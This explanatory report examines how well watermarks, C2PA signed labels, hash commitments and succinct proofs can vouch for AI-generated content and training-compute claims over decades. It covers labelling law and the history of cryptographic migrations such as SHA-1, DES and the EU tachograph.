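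For the same reason, a missing watermark proves little, as Southern (2026) explains for text from Claude in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Detectors that judge by style, without any mark, are a weak substitute. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the chance of such a detector ranking a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one is at most ½ + *d* − *d*²/2, where *d* measures how far the two kinds of writing differ, from 0 to 1. If *d* is 0.2, the limit is 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's guide to marking, judged that detectors of this type were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

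### How a signed label works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signed labels. Its *Content Credentials* (version 2.2, May 2025) describes a typical case in which a camera lists statements about a photograph, such as which device took it, and adds a fingerprint of the image. The camera signs the list and attaches a certificate linking the signing key to a named organisation or product. An AI service can label its images in the same way.

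To check the label, software recomputes the fingerprint, verifies the signature, and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on an approved list. C2PA keeps one list for the authorities that certify signers and another for those that issue time stamps, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*.

If the cryptography holds, nobody can alter the photograph or its label unnoticed. But the signature doesn't make the label's statements true, and C2PA leaves readers to judge them. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports on an iPhone 18 Pro camera mode that signs the image data at the sensor, before any app can change it. Developers objected that somebody could use it to photograph a fake picture on a screen, and the resulting photograph would still carry a valid signature.

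Labels also get lost, because they are separate from the image and many programs drop them when saving or sharing a file. C2PA's remedy is a watermark or searchable fingerprint that leads back to a stored copy of the label, which works only while somebody maintains the store.

| | Statistical watermark | Signed label |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on a cryptographic assumption | Outsiders cannot find the mark or add a false one | Nobody can change the file unnoticed or sign in another's name |
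| Does not depend on one | Whether the mark survives editing and removal; how often the detector is wrong by chance | Whether the statements are true; whether the label stays attached |
| Who can check | Whoever has the key, or a service that has it | Anyone |
| Main danger over the years | Somebody loses or leaks the key | Somebody breaks the signature algorithm |

### Old watermark keys

A developer can start using a new key at any time, but it cannot re-mark text and images that people have already copied. If it deletes an old key, nobody can detect the marks made with it. If a key leaks, anyone can add the mark to content that the model never produced. A company embarrassed by a genuine memo could circulate a marked copy and claim that AI had written it. A mark made with a leaked key is good evidence only if the content can be shown to predate the leak.

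Breaking the pseudorandom function could do similar harm. The developer's detector would still find old marks, but outsiders might also be able to find them and forge new ones.

Frequent key changes limit the damage from any one leak, but they make detection harder. Suppose a developer changes its key every month for 20 years, and its detector tries all 240 keys on every text. If each key gives a false alarm on one text in a million, all 240 together give a false alarm on about one in 4,200. The developer can restore the one-in-a-million rate by requiring more green tokens. For the 200-token text, this raises the threshold from 134 to 141 and cuts the share of marked texts detected from about 84% to 47%. The detector would still catch nearly all marked texts of 500 tokens. A checker who knows roughly when a text first appeared can try fewer keys.

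Someone has to keep all these keys secret for as long as the marks matter, and letting the public check content makes that harder. Bontcheva and colleagues ask providers to let outsiders check content for free. A provider can do this through an online service without sharing the key, which is much safer than distributing software that contains it. Researchers have also designed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key, but these hide a digital signature in the text, so they also depend on the signature algorithm.

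### Certificates, time stamps and withdrawn algorithms

A label has to last longer than the certificate used to sign it. Comparable industry rules for signing software, set out in *Certificate operational periods and key pair usage periods*, limit new certificates to 460 days. Short periods reduce the harm from a stolen key, but without further evidence, nobody could tell in 2030 whether a signature was made in 2026 or after the certificate expired.

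To keep labels valid after the signer's certificate expires, C2PA uses trusted time stamps, which the camera or service can request from a time-stamping authority when it signs. Software checking the label then tests whether the certificate was valid at the stamped time, rather than whether it is valid now. The time stamp remains acceptable after the authority's own certificate expires. A label without a valid time stamp fails once the signer's certificate expires. C2PA also recommends storing proof at the time of signing that the certificate had not been revoked, since the online service that provides this information may no longer exist when someone checks the label.

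C2PA's claim that a photograph's label "would remain valid indefinitely" may be true when certificates expire, but it doesn't cover broken algorithms. Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification allows RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits and several elliptic curves, including the two 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspected after the NSA's December advisory. A large quantum computer would break every signature algorithm it allows. The rules for time stamps use the same list of algorithms, so the stamp meant to prove a label's age could fail along with the label.

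When an algorithm fails, version 2.2 gives C2PA two choices. It can deprecate the algorithm, which bars it from new labels, but software must still accept it on old ones, so forgers could make backdated labels that pass. Or it can remove the algorithm, and software will reject every label that used it, including genuine ones with good time stamps. The sensible middle course would be to accept only labels that existed before a cut-off date, but the rules for withdrawing an algorithm do not provide for one.

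Archives cannot rely on adding newer stamps either. An archive could stamp a 2026 label again in 2032 with a stronger algorithm. But if the original stamp no longer counted, the software would use the 2032 date, find that the signer's certificate had expired by then, and reject the label. The new stamp would still help an expert examining it by hand.

Replacing the algorithm for new labels should be much easier than for chips. *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (Musings on Digital Identity, 2026) announced a standard way to write ML-DSA signatures in COSE, the format that C2PA uses. These signatures are long for a chip but add little to a photograph of several megabytes, which also has room for a second, hash-based signature.

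### A photograph from 2026 in a 2046 court

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of an oil spill in December 2026 with a phone that adds a C2PA label, and in 2046 the oil company argues in court that the picture is an AI fake. Assume the phone and the time-stamping authority both used elliptic-curve signatures, each had a new certificate with the longest life the software-signing rules allow, and forging such signatures became practical in 2033.

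| Date | Event | Does the label pass a check? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The phone signs the picture and the authority stamps the label | Yes |
| March 2028 | The phone's certificate expires | Yes, because of the time stamp |
| 2033 | Forgery becomes practical | Yes, but a backdated forgery would pass too |
| March 2038 | The authority's certificate expires | Yes, and so would a forgery |
| 2046 | The court examines the picture | Only if C2PA has kept the algorithm on one of its lists |

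By 2046 the label proves little, whether or not it passes verification. The court can still admit the photograph. Under the current Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering a picture needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, and the photographer's testimony will usually do. If the photographer has died, that side can instead use the rule's provision for documents at least 20 years old, which applies if the document's condition raises no suspicion and it was in a place where a genuine one would probably be. The picture is just old enough, but the time stamp can no longer prove its age, so that side needs other evidence of it.

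A newspaper could have solved this problem cheaply in 2027 by lodging the picture's SHA-256 fingerprint with a national library that keeps dated paper records. To fake a match in 2046, a forger would need to find a second preimage, meaning a different file with the same fingerprint, which is unlikely given the record of past hash functions. The fingerprint would show that the file existed in 2027 and so could not have come from a 2046 image generator, but it would not prove that the spill happened.

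### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as AI-made. The methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's web guide to the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market.

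The code is voluntary, but providers that sign it get a simpler way to show that they comply. For most images, audio and video, Bontcheva and colleagues ask for both a signed, time-stamped label and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry a label, so a watermark is enough. Anthropic has signed the code, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises watermarks in the text of new Claude models wherever the company offers those models, and signed labels on generated files where the format allows.

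Bontcheva and colleagues address one part of the ageing problem, the loss of old detectors. A provider may retire a detector only if it supplies a replacement that still recognises content marked earlier. If the provider closes down, it must give the detector to the authorities, who will then have to guard the old keys. But the code sets no expiry date for keys or algorithms, no minimum number of years for keeping a detector running, and no procedure for replacing a broken signature algorithm. The Commission's AI Office will review the code at least every two years and could add these.

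California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio, but not text, from services with more than a million monthly users. Providers must offer a free detector and embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and the date. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to August 2026. It also requires large platforms to show standard provenance data to users from 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones to offer labels from 2028. Like the EU code, the act has no rules on when a key or algorithm expires.

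The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation on electronic signatures provides for preservation services that keep a signature trustworthy beyond its "technological validity period". Neither Article 50 of the AI Act nor the code of practice requires AI providers to use such a service.

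## Verification of training and computing claims

An inspector who wants to know how a developer trained a model has much the same problem as the court in 2046, because the party with the most to hide wrote the records. Logs signed by the chips would help as long as the signature algorithm remains secure. The developer can also offer evidence that depends mainly on hash functions. It can commit to its training records and let the inspector re-run parts of the training, or it can use a proof system to produce a succinct proof, a short file that the inspector can check quickly.

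### A commit-and-replay check

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^26 operations. A developer declares a run in which 10,000 chips each did 10^15 useful operations a second for 100 days, a total of 8.6 × 10^25. The developer saved a snapshot of the model and of the training software's working state every 2.4 hours, which gives 1,001 snapshots with 1,000 segments of training between them. At three terabytes each, the snapshots fill about 100 large hard disks.

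The developer hashes each snapshot together with the data, code and settings for the segment that follows. It then hashes the results in pairs, as in the hash-based signatures for chip firmware, until one 32-byte fingerprint remains, and gives that to the inspector. The developer can later open any snapshot by supplying the file and the ten hashes (320 bytes in total) that connect it to the fingerprint.

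Once the inspector has the fingerprint, they pick some segments at random. For each one, the developer hands over the snapshots at both ends and everything needed to get from the first to the second. The inspector checks the hashes, repeats the training on machines they trust and compares the result with the second snapshot. Repeating one segment takes 24,000 chip-hours, or a day on 1,000 chips.

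If *F* of the *N* segments are false and the inspector re-runs *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − *F*/*N*)^*k*. The table gives the exact figures for 1,000 segments.

| Segments re-run | Share of the original computing | 1 false segment | 10 false | 50 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 5% | 40% | 93% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.6% |
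| 300 | 30% | 30% | 97% | Almost certain |

A 40% chance of detection per run may be enough if the developer trains often, because a developer that falsifies 50 segments in each of four runs has only a 13% chance of passing all four inspections.

The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a similar treaty check in 2023. In his version, the chips themselves would occasionally save snapshots for inspectors to collect, and governments would track where the chips went.

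### What replay can miss

The table's column for one false segment is the worrying one. A developer that secretly trained for twice as long could keep honest records for 999 segments and put the whole hidden improvement into the last. Ten random re-runs would have a 1% chance of finding it. The inspector should test every snapshot's performance, which takes little compute, and re-run any segment where the model improves unusually fast. A developer could avoid this check by spreading the improvement over 50 segments, but random re-runs would then be more likely to find a false one, as the table's last column shows.

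Proof of learning, a scheme published in 2021, checks a training run by re-running the steps where the weights changed most. Other researchers soon showed that a cheater could produce records that passed the check with less work than honest training takes. This was possible partly because the check had to tolerate small differences between runs, since chips add numbers in varying order and round them differently. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh removed those differences in tests on three types of Nvidia chip. They trained at higher precision than they needed and stored the rounding decisions for the second run to follow. When a re-run matches exactly, the inspector only has to compare fingerprints of the two runs.

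Replay cannot find a run that the developer never declared. Harack and colleagues list the burden of proving negative claims, such as the absence of undeclared runs, among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. The inspector needs to count the chips and account for their time. If 10,000 chips are unaccounted for over 100 days, they could have done a second run as large as the first. At a kilowatt each, they would have used roughly 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which is hard to hide and can be detected without cryptography.

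### How a succinct proof spreads an error

One false segment in a record of 1,000 is hard to find. A succinct proof avoids this problem by encoding the record so that an error in one place changes most of the encoded version.

The prover writes out the steps of the computation as a list of *k* numbers and treats them as describing a polynomial, a formula such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2. It then encodes the list by evaluating the polynomial at 4*k* points, which is a kind of error-correcting code called a Reed–Solomon code. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than *k* points, so changing a single number in the list changes more than three-quarters of the encoding. The prover commits to the encoding with a tree of hashes, and the checker asks for the values at randomly chosen positions and tests whether they are consistent with each other.

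Proving that a computation was done correctly takes far more computing than the computation itself, though proving is getting cheaper. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025), written for the Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on the Ethereum blockchain, reports that in nine months the time to prove a block of transactions fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell 45-fold. IFP points out that blockchains have vastly less data to verify than AI does. If proving took even 100 times as much computing as training, proving the run in the example would take a million chips another 100 days.

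Proofs about a model's answers are closer to practical use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that the model produced each response. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. They show which model answered a question, but would have to be combined with other evidence to show how much computing was used to train it.

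### Replacing the questioner with a hash function

In the exchange described above, a live checker chooses the positions after the prover has committed. In most systems, the prover instead hashes its own commitment and uses the output to choose the positions, so anyone can verify the finished proof later. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced this method in 1986. It assumes that the hash output is as good as an honest checker's choice.

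The method also lets a cheat make unlimited attempts in private. Suppose the developer with 50 false segments let a hash choose which ones the inspector re-runs. Ten re-runs would miss every false segment 60% of the time, so the developer would need about two tries. With 300 re-runs the chance falls to about one in 100 million, but one of the trillion-guess machines described earlier would still find a selection that works in a fraction of a second. An inspector who asks in person may therefore settle for odds of one in a thousand, while a proof without a questioner has to aim for one in 2^128.

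In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai constructed protocols that become insecure when a hash function replaces the verifier's random challenges, whichever hash function is used. The protocols were artificial, and builders of real systems mostly kept using the technique. In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov demonstrated the failure in a practical type of proof system. A dishonest prover who also writes the program can produce a valid-looking proof of a result the program did not give. The attack requires a specially built program, so it does not show that proofs about ordinary software are insecure.

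That condition gives less assurance under a treaty, because the developer under inspection writes the training program. The inspector can reduce the risk by approving the program before the run, or remove it by asking the questions live. But a live exchange convinces only the person who asked, because a tribunal reading the transcript in 2037 cannot tell whether the two sides agreed on the questions beforehand. Both governments could contribute random numbers in front of witnesses after the commitment, which would leave a record that neither side could have steered alone.

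### Conjectures about codes

A cheating prover can commit to a list that is not a proper encoding but matches one false encoding in some places and another elsewhere, and hope that the questions fall where the list passes the checks. How much this helps is a problem in coding theory, and the answer determines how many questions a proof must include. The figures for the four-fold encoding follow.

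| Basis | Chance that a cheat survives one question | Security per question | Questions needed for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved, simplest bound | 62.5% | 0.68 bits | 189 |
| Proved in 2020, the Johnson bound | 50% | 1 bit | 128 |
| Conjectured in 2020, up to the code's "capacity" | 25% | 2 bits | 64 |

Fewer questions make a smaller and faster proof, so many builders relied on the conjecture. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), nearly all hash-based systems in production depend on results of this type, and they have the full 128 bits of security they advertise only if the conjectures are true. A system that asks 64 questions has 128 bits of security by the last row and 64 bits by the second, before any extra protection.

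Late in 2025, researchers disproved the strongest versions of the proximity gaps conjecture. Kadianakis warned that a system advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80, which an attacker with a million machines could break in two weeks. Kambiré (2026), in *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*, then worked out in full a case where the conjecture fails for arithmetic modulo a prime number. The failure occurs very close to capacity, and moves closer as the encoding gets longer. It removes some of the claimed security but does not produce a forged proof.

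The Ethereum Foundation offered $1 million in prizes for settling the matter, according to *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026). *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) lists the open questions. Much of the answer came in September 2026. Joshua Brakensiek and four colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm can find every valid encoding that resembles a given list, almost up to capacity. Within days, Jeronimo extended the technique to the property that proof systems need, in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (2026). Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi say in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (2026) that AI helped resolve both problems.

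A weaker form of the conjecture is now a theorem, at least for arithmetic modulo a prime. It is hard to use because it limits a cheater's chance of success to roughly *n*^*C* ÷ *q*, where *n* is the length of the encoding, *q* is the number of values an entry can take, and *C* is a constant that depends on how close to capacity the builder wants to go. With about a million positions (2^20) and 128-bit numbers, this limit rules nothing out unless *C* is below 6.4. Jeronimo's theorem also applies only to "sufficiently large" lengths, which may exceed those in real systems.

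Binary arithmetic, which some newer systems prefer for speed, is in a worse position. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have ruled out a general guarantee of this type for a common binary setting. The paper itself improves the part that was already proved. When a system tests many lists at once by mixing them with random weights, the usual guarantee loses 20 to 30 bits in many practical cases. The paper mixes them differently, which lowers the proved limit on the chance of error from 2^−108 to about 2^−122 in an example with a million positions.

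### Young assumptions, and what builders did about them

| Assumption | Proposed | What happened | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hash function can replace the questioner | 1986 | Artificial counterexamples in 2003; a practical type of system in 2025 | 17 and 39 years |
| Codes give full security up to capacity | 2020 | Disproofs of the strongest versions in 2025 | 5 years |
| Over prime numbers, only a fixed number of valid encodings can resemble a given list | 2026 | Apparent counterexamples in November 2026 | Under a year |

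The last row comes from the white paper for S-two, a proof system from the company StarkWare. StarkWare drafted a new conjecture after the old one failed. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (2026) seems to contradict the new conjecture, because it describes cases below capacity in which the number grows in proportion to the length of the encoding.

DES lasted 20 years before anyone publicly recovered a key, and RSA at its larger sizes has lasted 49. The coding conjectures' five-year record is poor by comparison, and closer to SIKE's. But a builder can stop relying on these conjectures by asking 128 questions instead of 64, which replaces them with a theorem. Lengthening an RSA key can't do the same, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard at any size.

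The Ethereum Foundation took this approach. Kadianakis asked the teams building its proof systems to reach 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026, with proofs of at most 600 kilobytes, and 128 bits by the end of the year, with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes. A shared calculator would apply the latest bounds to every system. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) moved the second deadline up to early December and asked each team for a security argument covering its whole design, since parts that are sound separately may not be sound together. The foundation also runs a public contest in which people use AI agents to raise the proved security of one system, and a proof checker tests each entry.

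Other developers have added a second type of cryptography to their proof systems. *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the blockchain company announced a hash-based method on 29 November to use alongside its lattice-based one. Anthropic's lattice papers came out the next day.

Some proof systems use elliptic curves, which keep proofs to a few hundred bytes but raise the same doubts as elliptic-curve signatures. Hash functions are a better basis for a proof that people will still need to trust in 2037.

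Ordinary programming errors can do as much harm as a false conjecture. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) describes how an AI auditor found a mistake in a library for OpenVM, a widely used proof system. The mistake could have let a dishonest prover pass certain false checks in any program that used the library. The proof system itself was sound, and a new version has fixed the mistake.

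### Records between governments that distrust each other

Arms treaties last long enough for these problems to matter. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years until February 2026, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has no end date. A government may need to show a distrustful rival in year 12 that it kept the rules in year two.

Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet check compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They mainly propose that governments install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. A developer could bring its snapshots there for replay, and only the verdict would leave the site. This avoids the most awkward feature of replay, that the inspector receives a copy of the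 model.

They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train a model across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI, and that a treaty might have to cover even those secret uses. None of the four is that the cryptography fails, though a state that plans for a rival's secret training runs has as much reason to plan for the rival secretly finding a way to break the cryptography.

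Keeping the record is easier than making it. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so each government can file it on paper with the other's signature and the date. Neither government then depends on a digital signature from 2027 to show who supplied the fingerprint or when. Keeping the underlying files is a bigger burden, because the developer has to preserve three petabytes for the life of the treaty. A fingerprint is useless if the file it came from is lost, so the treaty should count a missing file as a failed inspection. Otherwise, a developer with a false record could avoid detection by deleting the file.

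### A commitment from 2027, challenged in 2037

Suppose the developer in the example hands over its fingerprint in December 2027, and in 2037 the other government alleges that the run used forbidden data. The developer then opens the segments the inspectors choose.

| What happened in the meantime | Is the 2027 commitment still good? |
|---|---|
| Researchers publish SHA-256 collisions in 2033 | Yes |
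| The developer's government could already find collisions in 2027, in secret | No |
| Somebody learns to find second preimages by 2037 | No, unless the parties committed to the same files again with a stronger function first |
| Somebody breaks the signature algorithm of 2027 | Yes, if both governments hold the dated paper copy |
| The developer used SHA-256 for a new run in 2035, after the collisions became public | The 2027 commitment is good; the 2035 one is not |

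In the first case the attack comes too late. The developer fixed its fingerprint in 2027, so it would now need to find a second preimage (different data with the same fingerprint). Based on the record of past hash functions, that is unlikely within ten years.

The second case is the dangerous one, because the developer could have prepared an honest and a false snapshot with the same fingerprint, and no later mathematical check would reveal it. To do this, the developer would need to be secretly far ahead of published attacks on SHA-256. If inspectors re-run the training segments before and after the snapshot, the false version would also have to follow from the previous snapshot and lead to the next one.

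Replaying a 2027 segment in 2037 would need about a thirtieth of the original chip-hours if chips double in speed every two years. But the new chips would have to imitate the rounding of the old ones exactly, and that could use up much of the saving. The parties could avoid this by keeping a few hundred of the original chips working in the data centre that both sides trust.

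## How long replacement takes

Two governments can protect a fingerprint made in 2027 by committing to the same files again with a stronger hash function, but they have to agree on the new function and use it before somebody breaks the old one. Such changes have been slow in the past. Moody and colleagues estimated in a 2024 draft that moving from a finished standard to full use in working systems takes 10 to 20 years.

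### SHA-1

When the first attack on SHA-1 appeared in 2005, its replacement, SHA-2, had been a standard for three years. In 2006 NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures by the end of 2010, and it later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

Websites took longer to replace SHA-1. Microsoft announced in 2013 that Windows would start rejecting SHA-1 certificates in 2017, and certificate authorities agreed to issue no new ones from January 2016. In October 2015 Symantec, one of the largest authorities, proposed issuing them for another year. The proposal failed that month, when Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin published their much lower estimate of what a collision would cost. Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting the certificates early in 2017, within a few weeks of the first collision.

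Even then, some equipment was not ready. In February 2016 browser makers let Symantec issue a few more SHA-1 certificates to the payments company Worldpay, because some 10,000 of its card terminals, already in shops, could not handle newer ones. The servers and browsers could all have switched on time.

In December 2022 NIST set the end of 2030 as the final date for all remaining uses of SHA-1, 25 years after the first attack on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030* reported that the US government will not buy modules that still use SHA-1 after that date. Manufacturers had eight years to submit new versions for testing, and NIST advised them to apply early because a queue usually forms before a deadline. According to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022), NIST's validation programme then listed 2,272 modules with SHA-1.

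### DES and Triple DES

The US government replaced DES in two steps. The first was Triple DES, which uses the old cipher three times with different keys:

ciphertext = E(K₃, D(K₂, E(K₁, block))),

where E is DES encryption and D is DES decryption. The middle step decrypts so that new machines can work with old ones. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and the result is ordinary DES. A bank could therefore install Triple DES equipment one branch at a time.

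In 1999 NIST made Triple DES the preferred version and restricted single DES to old systems. It withdrew single DES in 2005, 13 years after the first theoretical attack and eight years after volunteers recovered a key. AES had been available since 2001, so Triple DES should have been needed only briefly, but NIST went on approving it for encryption until the end of 2023.

Triple DES inherited the 64-bit blocks of DES, a weakness that longer keys could not repair. After about 2^32 blocks (34 gigabytes) are encrypted under one key, two encrypted blocks will probably match, and a match leaks information about the data. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used such matches to recover a web login cookie from 785 gigabytes of traffic in under two days. The NSA's suggestion of 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap carries a similar risk, because owners who have just installed it have less reason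 to hurry to replace it.

### The digital tachograph

The digital tachograph resembles the proposed AI chips more closely than a website does. The EU requires one in most heavy lorries and coaches to record driving time. The device sits in a vehicle owned by the company under inspection, and it signs its records so that police and labour inspectors can trust them.

An appendix to a 2002 EU regulation required digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, to use 1,024-bit RSA and SHA-1 for signatures and Triple DES for encryption. The device became compulsory in new lorries in May 2006. By then Shamir and Tromer had published a design for a machine to factor 1,024-bit numbers, and Wang, Yin and Yu had found an attack on SHA-1. The law had not changed, so manufacturers kept fitting new lorries with tachographs that used these algorithms until June 2019, more than five years after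 NIST stopped approving 1,024-bit RSA and SHA-1 for new signatures.

The second generation uses elliptic curves, AES and the SHA-2 family. Its rules define three sets of algorithms of increasing strength, so the EU can move to a stronger set without designing a new system. But all three sets depend on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer would break them all.

The first compulsory second-generation units came more than five years after the new law of February 2014. The Commission needed two years to write the technical rules, and manufacturers had about three more to build and certify the equipment. The law was mainly meant to add satellite positioning and remote checks, and the cryptography changed along with them.

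The 2014 law would have let lorries that cross borders keep their old units until 2034. In 2020 the EU brought the date forward to the end of 2024, mainly to enforce its rules on foreign hauliers. Lorries that stay in the country where they are registered did not have to replace theirs. The new units accept first-generation driver cards, which are valid for five years, so they also have to support the old algorithms.

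| Migration | First theoretical attack | End of new use | Final withdrawal | Attack to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, US government | 1992 | 1999, except in old systems | 2005 | 13 years |
| DES and Triple DES together | 1992 | 2023 for encryption | 2023 | 31 years |
| SHA-1, website certificates | 2005 | 2016 | 2017 | 12 years |
| SHA-1, US government | 2005 | 2013 for signatures | 2030 (planned) | 25 years |
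| First-generation tachograph | 2005, on SHA-1 | 2019 | 2024 for lorries that cross borders | Nearly 20 years |

These figures partly reflect how urgent people thought the work was. After a theoretical attack, owners can wait without harm, and many do. They would presumably move faster after a practical break. But the tachograph's last stage took five and a half years even with a legal deadline, because somebody had to fit a new unit in each lorry.

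### Key exchange has moved faster

Post-quantum key exchange has spread unusually quickly. NIST published the ML-KEM standard in August 2024. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. By December 2026, 73% of its connections from human users used post-quantum key exchange, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

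Old and new software can easily coexist on the web. At the start of a connection, the browser offers the server both an old cryptographic method and a new one, and the server uses the new one if it can. A few companies make most browsers and update them automatically, and Cloudflare can upgrade millions of websites at once.

Signatures are harder to replace because a certificate has to work for every device that checks it. The certificates behind Cloudflare's connections still use the older algorithms. The security company Artemis told gHale that 95% of the certificates it sees among its customers use 2,048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum. According to Moody and colleagues, standards bodies first revise the communication protocols, then developers update software libraries and manufacturers update or redesign hardware modules. Certificate authorities have to support the new algorithms before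 the applications that depend on them can switch.

Under a treaty, replacement also requires negotiation. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Bouke, 2026) notes that China is developing its own post-quantum algorithms, while Germany and France have hybrid requirements that differ from the US approach. American and Chinese inspectors might each distrust the other side's preferred signature scheme. They could require both signatures on every report, but chips would then need room for two algorithms.

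### Mosca's inequality

In the 2010s Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether a migration will finish in time. Let *x* be the number of years the protection must last, *y* the number of years replacement takes, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the present algorithm. If

*x* + *y* > *z*,

it is already too late to protect everything. The old algorithm stays in use for *y* more years, and whatever it protects on its last day must stay safe for another *x*.

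Suppose a company's model weights must stay secret for two years after they are sent, replacing the key exchange takes three years, and attackers will be able to break the current one four years from now. Weights sent during the first two years will no longer be sensitive by then, but anyone who recorded weights sent during the third year will be able to decrypt them while they are still sensitive. Starting a year earlier would have prevented this loss. Starting now is still worthwhile because it protects everything sent after the third year.

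Bouke uses a version of the same arithmetic that sets the deadline for protecting a secret at the date of the break minus the years the secret must last. That deadline may already have passed for diplomatic and health records. Subtracting the replacement time as well gives the latest safe start, *z* − *x* − *y* years from now.

Nobody knows *z*, but the historical failure rate of 2.9% a year from the five-algorithm example gives an estimate of the chance of a break within *x* + *y* years. The last column repeats the calculation using both ends of the rate's 95% interval.

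| What needs protection | *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* | Chance of a break in that time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 | 3 | 5 | 13% | 3–34% |
| Model weights, with replacement in six months | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7% | 1–19% |
| Weights trained on records that must stay secret for 20 years | 20 | 3 | 23 | 48% | 13–86% |
| Signed treaty records | 15 | 5 | 20 | 44% | 11–81% |
| Live checks of a chip with a permanent key | 0 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 6–57% |

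Two years is a cautious shelf life for ordinary weights, because free models usually catch up sooner. Three years is a guess at how long a large company would take to change its systems without a crisis. For treaty records, the 15-year shelf life is the length of New START, and the five-year replacement time is roughly what the EU needed to get from a new tachograph law to the first compulsory devices. If replacement instead took 14 years, as long as the time between the SHA-1 attack and the second-generation tachograph, the treaty's risk would rise from 44% to 57%.

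The percentages for weights and signatures are probably too low, because the historical rate is only a minimum for public-key cryptography. At three times the historical rate, the 13% becomes 35% and the 44% becomes 82%. If the quantum computer that IBM plans for 2033 can break elliptic curves, *z* is about seven years. The company with ordinary weights would then have to start by the end of 2028, and the treaty partners would have had to start in 2013.

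This result does not apply to fingerprints that both governments hold on dated paper, because their credibility does not depend on a signature. For these, the hash function has to resist collisions only during the five years of continued use. That lowers the 44% to 13%, plus about 5% for a second-preimage attack at some point in the 20 years.

The tachograph shows why a small *x* helps. Replacement took nearly 20 years from the 2005 attack, and a company has to keep the records for about one year. A practical chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 came in 2020, after 15 years, so the EU failed Mosca's test by about six years. The harm seems to have been slight. Known cheats have mostly tampered with the device's inputs, for example by putting a magnet on the lorry's motion sensor, which costs far less than a $75,000 collision. The device also writes most of the record itself, so a driver has little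 chance to prepare two versions. A developer that writes its own training records has much more freedom to do so, and a treaty needs those records for longer.

### The deadlines as of 5 December 2026

The current deadlines leave far less time than earlier migrations took.

| Who set it | Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems |
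| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, earlier for critical systems | Their own systems |
| Cloudflare | End of 2027 | Its own systems |
| Google | 2029 | Its own systems |
| White House | End of 2030 for key exchange, end of 2031 for signatures | The most important civilian federal systems |
| NIST's 2024 draft | 2030 for weaker keys, 2035 for all | Every quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithm in NIST's standards |

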